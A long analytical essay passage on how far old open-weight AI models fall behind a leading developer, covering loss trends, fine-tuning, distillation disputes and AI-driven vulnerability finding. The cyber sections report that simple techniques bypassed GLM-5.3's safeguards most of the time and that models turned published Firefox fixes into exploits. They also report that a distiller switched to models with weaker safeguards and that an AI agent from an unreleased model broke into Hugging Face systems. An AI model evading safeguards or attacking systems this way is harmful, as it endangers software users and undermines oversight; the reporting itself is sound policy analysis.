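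nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If each company sped up once, when it learned to train reasoning models on a large scale, then the second acceleration is Anthropic getting the same benefit later. The best AI would then keep improving quickly, but there would be less reason to expect the speed to double again. For the holder of a fixed copy, this is the difference between a bad trend and one that keeps getting worse.

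### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on benchmarks, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before it is trained to be an assistant.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, nine months bring about as much improvement as five years did before.

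This doesn't mean that old copies now fall behind seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A company could therefore pull far ahead without any change in its pretraining loss.

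Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from 5 December on the reverse case, in which the loss breaks its earlier trend but the ECI and METR's own index don't. METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the break may simply be OpenAI catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the sudden improvement is a backlog that OpenAI can use only once. A few months of data can't settle this. If the faster fall continues through 2027, a backlog will become a much less convincing explanation.

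### Models nobody outside can test

All the lags above compare open models with closed models that the public can use. A consolidator would use its best model, released or not. Epoch and Raschka both mention that leading companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models.

Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming that it finished training in mid-February 2026. Adding 114 days to the 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro would give a lag of 207 days, or almost seven months. At Mozilla's rate of progress, a 114-day head start lets the leader handle tasks 1.6 times as long, and a 218-day head start lets it handle tasks about 2.5 times as long.

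Open developers also have models they haven't released yet, so the gap between them and closed developers may be smaller than this suggests. But those models don't help someone who has only the published weights.

Forethought expects the leading project to keep its most dangerous systems to itself. If it does, the lag could grow just when it matters most, while outsiders would see a stable one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company hesitated to publish its loss figures because they show competitors where it stands. OpenAI published them only because it decided that shared safety measures were more urgent.

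### Does benchmark distance measure strategic distance?

A lag of half a year is weak evidence of who would win a conflict. Benchmarks can be a poor guide even for ordinary work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own research and design work. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, which the best closed models handled well.

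Tests also become less informative as models improve. Once the leader solves nearly every task in a benchmark, an old model can narrow the gap in scores while the leader pulls further ahead on harder work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

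For jobs with a fixed threshold, however, the gap can matter much less than its size suggests. Mozilla notes that both kinds of model can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve, so its factor of 1.74 affects only the jobs in between.

The odds in a direct contest depend heavily on how strength is measured. Kimi K2.6 and Fable 5.2 are almost a year apart. If strength were proportional to ECI score, Tullock's formula with m = 1 would give K2.6 a 47 percent chance of beating Fable 5.2. If strength were proportional to task length, and a year of lag shortened task length as much as in Mozilla's fit, K2.6's chance would be about 18 percent. With m = 2, the chances would be 43 percent and 5 percent.

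Benchmarks also usually test one model working alone, with a similar budget for each model, so they leave out the leader's advantage in chips. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. Testing whether an old copy can still protect a hospital from the leader's AI would mean setting the two against each other on a realistic replica of the hospital's systems, and repeating the test each time the leader improves.

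## Whether the holders of an old model can keep it current

People start modifying a popular open-weight model within days of its release, but estimates of how fast an old model falls behind usually assume that nobody works on it. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the methods then available for improving a trained model. Most of these methods raised scores on the relevant tests as much as training the model with five times the computation would have, and some raised them as much as training with more than 20 times the computation. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

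The leader can also apply nearly all of these methods to a better model. An improvement that both sides make can bring an old model up to a fixed threshold, but it doesn't help much in a contest with the leader's model.

### What goes out of date

Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, so the model has no information about later elections, drugs or tax rules. Retrieval fixes most of this cheaply. A program searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model, which then only has to read the current tax rate, for example. Llama 3.1 can take in a few hundred pages at a time. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the holders still have a copy that nobody has tampered with.

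Retrieval works less well when the way of doing a task has changed. A programmer can give an old model the manual for a new version of a code library, but the model learned from thousands of examples of the old version and tends to write code for that one. With tools, the model can fix many of these mistakes by running its code, reading the error message and trying again. Tools help less with a new field of research, where a few hundred pages may not be enough to explain what an expert would know.

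Old models also need software to connect them to outside tools. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, now a common way to do this, four months after Llama 3.1 came out, but a small translation program can make an old model work with it. Somebody also has to keep the software that runs the model working on new chips, which is routine as long as enough people still use the model.

The holders of an old model also need a source for the documents they give it. Google runs the most popular search engine and competes to build the best AI. If Google became the leading AI developer, people who looked everything up through its search engine would still depend on it for news, even if their model was independent. They would need their own archives and search tools.

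An old model also becomes expensive to run compared with newer ones, and retrieval doesn't fix that. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and its successor Qwen4-Max both have 2.4 trillion parameters, but the new model uses 71 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of 95 billion. According to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), it also needs 24 to 35 percent fewer tokens per task on Alibaba's own test of office work. The cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, partly because Alibaba cut its prices. The two models came out only three months apart, and people who downloaded the older one get none of these savings.

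### Further training

Fine-tuning on new data can teach a model a hospital's terminology, a minority language or the style of a country's court rulings. It is a poor way to add individual facts, which retrieval supplies more reliably. Too much training on a narrow subject can also make the model worse at other tasks.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle to retraining a model than to running it. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer has to store how each parameter is changing as well as its value. That is about 6.5 terabytes, or 81 H100 chips, for Llama 3.1 405B, and 45 terabytes, or 560 chips, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A university with 300 chips could retrain all of the Llama model but not all of the Kimi model. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which takes little more memory than running the model.

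Reinforcement learning can do more. The model attempts tasks that a computer can check, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. In 2025, the research project Agentica and the company Together AI used this method to build DeepSWE from Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model. They trained it on 4,500 programming tasks for six days with 64 H100 chips. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, the share of real software problems it solved rose from 23 to 42 percent. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the final training run would cost about $18,000 to $28,000.

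This is a large gain for little money, but it applies only to work that can be tested automatically, and much of what matters to a town council or a hospital can't be. Reinforcement learning may also add less new ability than the scores suggest. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, let models try each problem many times. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first try, but with enough tries the original models solved more of the problems. So the training had mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Leading companies use far more computation for reinforcement learning, and may gain new abilities from it that a university would not.

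An old model may not be reliable enough for everyday jobs. A tax office, for example, would have little use for a model that fills in a form correctly 70 percent of the time, though it might use one that does so 99 percent of the time.

### More attempts, and who can afford them

Holders can also spend more computation on each question by letting the model reason longer or produce many answers and picking the best. DeepSWE's score rose from 42 percent to 59 percent when its developers generated several solutions to each problem and selected one.

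A weaker model can sometimes overtake a better one if it is given many attempts at the same problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open-weight model from DeepSeek up to 250 attempts at each of a set of software problems. It solved 16 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) got a model with 3 billion parameters to beat Llama 3.1 405B at competition mathematics by using a second model to score its attempts.

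Both results depend on recognising a right answer. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the tests, and a lawyer has no such test for 250 draft contracts. The method also needs the model to succeed at least occasionally. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds one time in ten needs 22 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A model that succeeds one time in a hundred needs 230, and one that succeeds one time in ten thousand needs about 23,000. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true numbers are higher.

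A leading developer can do all this too, probably with far more chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Horinger ran an old model and Colossus 2 ran a better one that needed the same computation per attempt, the better model could make about 14 attempts for each attempt by the old one. Suppose the old model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts and the better one in 50 percent. With 20 attempts, the old model has a 64 percent chance of solving the problem. The better model has a 94 percent chance after four attempts, and could make 280 in the time the old model makes 20.

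Few holders have anything like the Horinger site. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the world's computing power for the most advanced AI. In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, the blogger peteridah compares open weights to a free blueprint for an engine, because people still have to pay for the factory, the steel and the fuel. He expects open models to move power towards whoever owns the chips and the electricity.

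Extra computation is therefore most useful where nobody is competing. A health ministry that wants to check its old software for errors can let an old model work for a month. It doesn't matter that the dominant developer could have done it in an afternoon, unless that developer is looking for the same errors to exploit them.

### Distillation

Of these methods, only distillation passes on some of the leader's progress. To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones.

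When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it compared two ways of improving Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. After reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 47 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest. After training instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger R1, it scored 73 percent. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the previous summer, scored 9 percent.

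A much smaller effort can also work. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the same Alibaba model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the AIME score from 27 percent to 50 percent, then to 57 percent when they extended the model's reasoning. The contest has 30 questions, so each one is worth more than three percentage points.

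The timing helped these gains, because models had just learned to reason at length and the older ones already had much of the mathematical knowledge they needed to do the same. Distillation may add less when the leader's advantage comes from knowledge or skills that a small old model has no room for. A student trained to imitate its teacher's answers will also rarely get far beyond the teacher. But distillation also helps outside mathematics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's own experiments, in which distillation considerably improved coding, reasoning and work as an agent. The student also became more capable in subjects that the training examples hardly covered.

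### The dispute over Kimi K3

Most AI companies forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The accusation became a diplomatic matter in July, a week after Moonshot presented Kimi K3. In *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, Chow (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese firms could face sanctions. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), repeated the allegation in a joint advisory in September. They call distillation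 the core of these companies' strategy and think it has made their models much faster and cheaper to develop.

In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new leading model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Other critics said that the government had offered no justification, and that nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers.

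Xian is right that nobody trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in two weeks. But developers usually add distilled answers near the end of training, and this step can take days or less. Some customers also had access to Fable 5 in June, before the US government's intervention led Anthropic to withdraw it. Given these dates, Fable is unlikely to account for most of K3's ability, but it could have made K3 somewhat better.

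The published evidence for the narrower claim about Fable is mixed. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and says the campaign targeted its Opus models, which are less capable than Fable. The three agencies name Fable 5 as a source for K3, but they were careless about dates in their advisory. They say DeepSeek was distilling Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, although Anthropic didn't release that model until September.

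In the July letter published by Microsoft, companies defended distillation without naming Moonshot. They wrote that developers widely use it to improve and test models, and that governments should punish unlawful extraction directly instead of restricting the method. Anthropic and the three agencies also accept that distillation is legitimate in itself, so the disagreement is mostly about permission, fake accounts and what the government should do about them.

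How much of open models' ability comes from copying matters more to the people who rely on them. If most of it does, open models will fall much further behind once the leader finds a way to stop the copying. To find out, someone would have to compare K3 with a version trained without any of Claude's answers, and only Moonshot could easily do that.

### Could the leader open a gap of one to two years?

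Anthropic thinks that copying American models through distillation helps Chinese developers a lot in keeping up. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper, puts the American lead over China at several months or more. It says Chinese models are this close because of talent, distillation, and chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or use in foreign data centres. Anthropic believes the US and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop both the copying and the evasion of chip controls. China would then not get the abilities that American models gained in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

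At the lag Mozilla measured, the leader can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as the follower can. At the rate of progress in Mozilla's fit, that ratio would be about 4.5 with a 12-month lag and about 21 with a 24-month lag.

The argument about chips is the stronger half of the paper. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also argues that Chinese researchers can't make up for the shortage with better algorithms alone, because finding them takes many experiments, which require chips. Even distillation needs some computing power.

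The 12-to-24-month range is a judgement, though, and Anthropic competes with the companies it wants the government to restrict. Enforcement would also have to work nearly everywhere. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in January to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, but the Senate had not passed it when the paper came out. A distiller that one company blocks can go to another. According to Anthropic's September report, Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and then turned to an older Claude model and to a competitor's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

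Anthropic aims to keep the Chinese government from leading in AI. But Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, so measures that serve this aim would also leave everyone else with worse open-weight models. A Brazilian hospital that wanted an alternative to American AI, for example, would lose some of its bargaining power because of a policy aimed at the Chinese army. Someone who fears an American actor consolidating power more than a Chinese one would consider this a serious drawback.

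### If the best models are no longer for sale

Distillation requires access to the stronger model. Anthropic has seen attempts to distill its publicly available models but none to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected organisations. Keeping a model from the public therefore seems to have prevented distillation so far.

Suppose a leader sells only a model that is a year behind its best internal one, and a follower needs three months to copy it. Even a perfect copy will then be 15 months behind. At the rate in Mozilla's fit, the leader's internal model could do tasks more than six times as long as the copy could. If the leader sells nothing, the holders of old models can still improve them using saved answers and other companies' models. But the saved answers won't get better, and the other companies may be well behind the leader.

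A company that pays for its chips with sales can't easily cut off its customers. Anthropic names revenue as one of America's main advantages over China. A government that has taken over a company, or an AI with its own factories, would have less to lose. Governments can also cut off foreigners while domestic sales continue. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June began with such a restriction. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US Commerce Department required licences only for foreign users, but Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones and disabled the models for everybody. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

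The leader could also keep selling its model but make the answers less useful to copy. Anthropic already conceals Claude's full reasoning, which is especially valuable training material. The three security agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation. A consolidator could go further and slant the answers in its own favour. An old model is useful as a second opinion partly because the leader did not influence it, and training it on the leader's answers would make it less independent. Holders can protect themselves by keeping the original model alongside the updated one, which requires only some extra storage space.

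### Whether new open models will keep coming

A new release helps holders more than any of these methods, because somebody else has paid for the training. The latest signs are mixed.

In August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first open-weight model in the top Max series. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max, but it is keeping that model's weights closed and plans to publish only smaller models of the new generation, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Alibaba has reason to protect the new model. It says Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026), though the model came first in only four of the 16 tests that Alibaba published.

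Meta also keeps its best model closed while publishing a weaker one. Giving a model away helps a company that is behind gain users and goodwill, but a company near the front loses sales by doing so. If more developers follow Meta's approach, new open models will keep appearing, but they will be deliberately weaker than their developers' closed ones. Moonshot has so far been an exception, publishing K3 and then K3.1 Pro.

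Amazon's release of Ergo makes the supply of new open models less dependent on China. But Ergo was much further behind the best closed models at its release than K3.1 Pro was. If Chinese companies stopped publishing open models, people could still get new ones, but they would be noticeably worse.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, and notes that developers of closed models would benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. Less than a week later, OpenAI had signed the letter against premature restrictions. Dario Amodei doesn't want a ban either, but in his statement for Anthropic he asks for rigorous testing before release and controls on powerful chips. Chip controls alone could considerably reduce the number of good open models, even without a law against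 publishing them.

China could also restrict releases. Peteridah quotes a July speech in which Xi Jinping called on the world to encourage open source in AI, but wanted AI to remain "secure and controllable". Publishing a model's weights means giving up control of it, so the government may stop supporting open releases if it decides a model is too useful to its enemies.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guaranteed access to the best models and keep open-weight models in case those guarantees fail. They think these countries can realistically control where a model runs, what data it uses and how people use it, but can't train new models at the leaders' pace. They also consider open-weight models more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. A country that follows this advice should download good models while they are available, along with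 the software to run and fine-tune them, and buy enough chips to run the models.

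## Older models in cyber defence and attack

A country that has downloaded good models and bought the chips to run them can still lose both if the dominant developer can break into its computers. Cybersecurity is also the field where researchers have done the most to compare weaker and stronger models on the same tasks, so it offers the best evidence on how an old model fares in a contest.

An attacker usually needs one usable flaw, or a short chain of them, while a defender has to close every flaw the attacker could find. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 serious flaws. The hospital's old model can find 60 of them, and the leader's model can find the same 60 and 35 more. If the hospital fixes everything its model finds, the leader still has 35 ways in. If the leader is instead defending the same software and fixes all 95 flaws its model finds, someone attacking with the old model finds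 nothing.

Closing almost every flaw doesn't help a defender much. Even a hospital with a 99 percent chance of closing each of 50 flaws has only about a 60 percent chance of closing them all.

An attacker with an old model can still succeed in two ways. The old model may find a flaw that the better one missed. The leader can guard against this by downloading the same model and running it on its own software first, but the holders of old models can't do the same with the leader's private model. The attacker can also use a flaw that already has a fix, because it stays open on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

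### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave only selected organisations access, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Some security companies replied that much cheaper models could already do much of the same work. If they were right, old open-weight models would be more useful for defence than their benchmark scores suggest.

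*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, reports tests by Aisle, the security company he founded. Aisle took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models, six of them open-weight. All eight detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. A subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder. Only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b produced a full explanation of it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 produced a partial one, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

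Aisle gave the models the flawed function, an explanation of what it does with data from the network, and often a hint about the kind of mistake to consider. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this help its main objection to the study. A commenter under *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares the test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real job is to find the needle in a haystack. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what these models would do in an unaided search. He replies that a well-designed system would narrow the search by itself and give the model pieces of code like the ones Aisle used. But Aisle didn't test such a system here, and its models had no tools and couldn't run code.

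The models also raised many false alarms. After a reader pointed out that one of them still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Aisle gave six of the models the repaired version three times each. They wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Repaired code closely resembles the flawed original, so the models would probably do better on ordinary code. But even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when flaws are rare. If 10 of a program's 10,000 functions have a serious flaw, and a model flags all 10 plus 1 percent of the others, about 100 of its 110 reports will be wrong. At the rate in Aisle's test, more than 6,600 reports would be wrong.

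Fort concludes that the system around the model, which chooses where to look and checks the results, matters more than the model. In a reply to his critics, he cites the record of Aisle's own system, which has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. This record is good evidence for the system but much weaker evidence for old open models, because Aisle used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

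Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are closed models that anyone could pay to use. R Street's *Model Panic*, a think tank's defence of open-source AI, claims that both Aisle and Vidoc got comparable results with older open-weight models, but it is wrong about Vidoc.

Vidoc left more of the search to the models than Aisle did. It gave them the file that contained a known flaw, and the model under test divided it into pieces (at least 42 in the FreeBSD case). Separate copies of the model then examined one piece each and could look at the rest of the code. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in the cryptography library Botan in all three attempts. Only Opus found the OpenBSD flaw, and neither model fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg or wolfSSL.

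Choosing the right file still eliminated most of the search. Vidoc spent less than $30 per file, so scanning a project with 10,000 files could cost up to $300,000, not including the cost of checking the reports. A government could afford that for its most important software, but a hospital couldn't.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The gap between models was clearer when they had to build a working attack. Bruce Schneier notes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model managed two. He also complains that the public can't tell how often Mythos wrongly flagged sound code.

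Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure building attacks, but it could not tell whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations in May was 262 percent above its 2025 level. However, Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's sudden success at finding bugs both to much better models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering their results.

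A model that can build attacks also helps defenders, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos raised fewer false alarms. A defender with an older model might therefore find many of the same flaws but need more skilled people to sort the real flaws from the false alarms, and most organisations have few such people.

In July, open models were still far behind closed ones at exploiting software flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test in which Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component. It never ran its own code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

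That changed within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. It delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, found that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In the analysis's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI soon had independent evidence of the model's abilities.

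### Attacks made from published fixes

Mozilla publishes the source code of Firefox, including security fixes, before it ships the new version to users. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements rather than security repairs. The time between a fix appearing in public and reaching users is called the patch gap.

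*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3 could exploit this gap. The researchers gave it only what was public on the day each Firefox version came out. It had to recognise which changes were security fixes and build an attack on users who didn't have them yet. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who merely opened the attacker's web page.

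Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computation. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, mostly because the researchers had to experiment and build a realistic test environment, so a beginner might not have been able to do the same for $1,000. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computation.

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes an earlier, similar experiment in which the company's own model, Mythos Preview, turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into attacks that could run code. GLM 5.3's six out of six doesn't show that it is the better attacker, because it could choose the most promising fix in each version and its goal was to steal a file rather than run code.

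These results mean slow patching is much more dangerous. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If developers publish fixes evenly through the week and include each one in the next update, an attacker who needs two days could exploit about 71 percent of the flaws before the update comes out, and one who needs 12 hours about 93 percent. An organisation that installs updates only every three months gives attackers many more weeks. Hiding the source code helps only somewhat, since Mythos Preview also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to Windows, whose code isn't public.

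Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to release, then release them quickly. They don't say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn warns that cheap models capable of dangerous hacking are already available to anyone, and urges the industry to use the best AI to find and repair flaws in the time that is left. The hard part, according to jyn, is installing the repairs.

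A published fix shows an attacker where to look, roughly as Aisle did for its models. An old model can therefore keep producing new attacks for years after its release, as long as developers keep publishing fixes and users are slow to install them. This puts hospitals and town councils at risk, but a dominant developer that updates its own machines immediately has much less to fear, so the continued ability of old models to attack is a poor check on it.

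One result of the Firefox experiment should still worry a leader. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw, which nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next version. By then, Mozilla had been using Mythos Preview for months to look for flaws in Firefox. A defender with access to a better model can still miss a flaw that a weaker model can use, at least in a program as large as a browser.

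### An open model in a real incident

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated an attack by analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The team first tried leading models through commercial services, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself, which also kept the records from going to another company.

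The open model didn't prevent the break-in, and nobody tested how well a closed model without those safeguards would have done the analysis. But mistakes matter less when working out what an attacker did than when stopping the attack, because the records don't change while the defender studies them and a team can check its conclusions. Hugging Face recommends that defenders keep a tested model on their own machines for work that commercial services refuse. An old model could do this work for a long time, though a more capable attacker might leave fewer records or misleading ones.

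### Who gets delayed when a model is withheld

Commey's paper is mainly a mathematical model of when a developer should publish an AI system's weights. Commey points out that withholding a dangerous system delays only those who can't get the same capability some other way. This limits the common argument that withholding gives defenders time.

An adequate substitute is another model that is good enough for a particular job within the period that matters. A model can be an adequate substitute for finding flaws without being one for carrying out an attack or installing repairs. People may get a substitute by building it, stealing it, distilling it, buying access through a middleman or waiting for a competitor to publish one. Commey combines these routes into a yearly acquisition rate, λ. The chance of having a substitute after t years is

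1 − e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's main example, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. The adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and the defenders 1.43. After one year, 61 percent of the adversaries have a substitute, but only 50 percent of the defenders do.

Restricting the model gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they acquire the capability faster than defenders do. Publishing it therefore helps the slower group more. In the example, publication would raise the share of defenders with the capability after one year by 50 percentage points, and the share of adversaries by 39.

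Several other things can outweigh this advantage, so Commey doesn't conclude that publishing is best. Casual attackers may have no other way to get such a model, so they gain almost everything from publication. The capability may be worth more to an attacker than to a defender. Safeguards still discourage some casual misuse, even though experts can remove them. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

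The paper compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, and giving selected defenders a head start before publishing was best in 31 percent. Keeping the model under control was best in 18 percent, and publishing with few restrictions in 7 percent. With wider ranges for the assumptions, control was best in 32 percent. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures don't measure how likely each policy is to be right. But they show that expecting adversaries to get the model anyway isn't enough to decide between the policies.

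A head start works only if defenders install their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders install protection at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Glasswing gave its members nearly five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. With Commey's λ of 0.95, a defender that needs about five months on average (μ = 2.5) has a 55 percent chance of being protected in time. One that needs two years on average has a 16 percent chance.

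In one of Commey's special cases, the adversary already has the capability. Withholding the model then doesn't delay that adversary and deprives defenders of a tool, though it may still be justified because it keeps the model from other attackers. This case fits a consolidator better than the main example does, because a leader always has its own best model. Keeping that model private therefore doesn't protect people who fear the leader.

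The paper is less useful for judging how long an old copy will last, because it assumes that a substitute stays adequate once someone has it. That may be true for analysing records of an old attack, but the standard for defending a network against the leader changes, so a copy that is adequate this year may not be next year.

### Would verified software make old models sufficient?

Vitalik Buterin expects defenders to win eventually, partly because of current trends. He says that carefully written code has fewer and fewer bugs per thousand lines, and that developers increasingly isolate programs so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the others. The bug figures come from an AI-written survey of the literature, so they are weak evidence. Buterin accepts that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find lots of bugs. In the longer term, he is counting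 on AI to formally verify code as well as find bugs.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires. A fairly small program without any AI can check each step of the proof, no matter who wrote it. If a proof shows that a program never writes outside its own memory, even a superintelligence can't make it do so, provided the proof's assumptions hold. Defending that program against that kind of flaw therefore doesn't require a new model, or any model.

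A security proof covers only what it specifies. The protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks had been proved secure when Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it in 2017. The proof did not address what happens when a device installs the same key twice, so their attack did not contradict it. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that steals secrets from programs with no ordinary bugs by exploiting the way processors guess what to do next. A leader with much better AI would probably find more unforeseen attacks like these, and a defender with an old model might not even understand what had happened.

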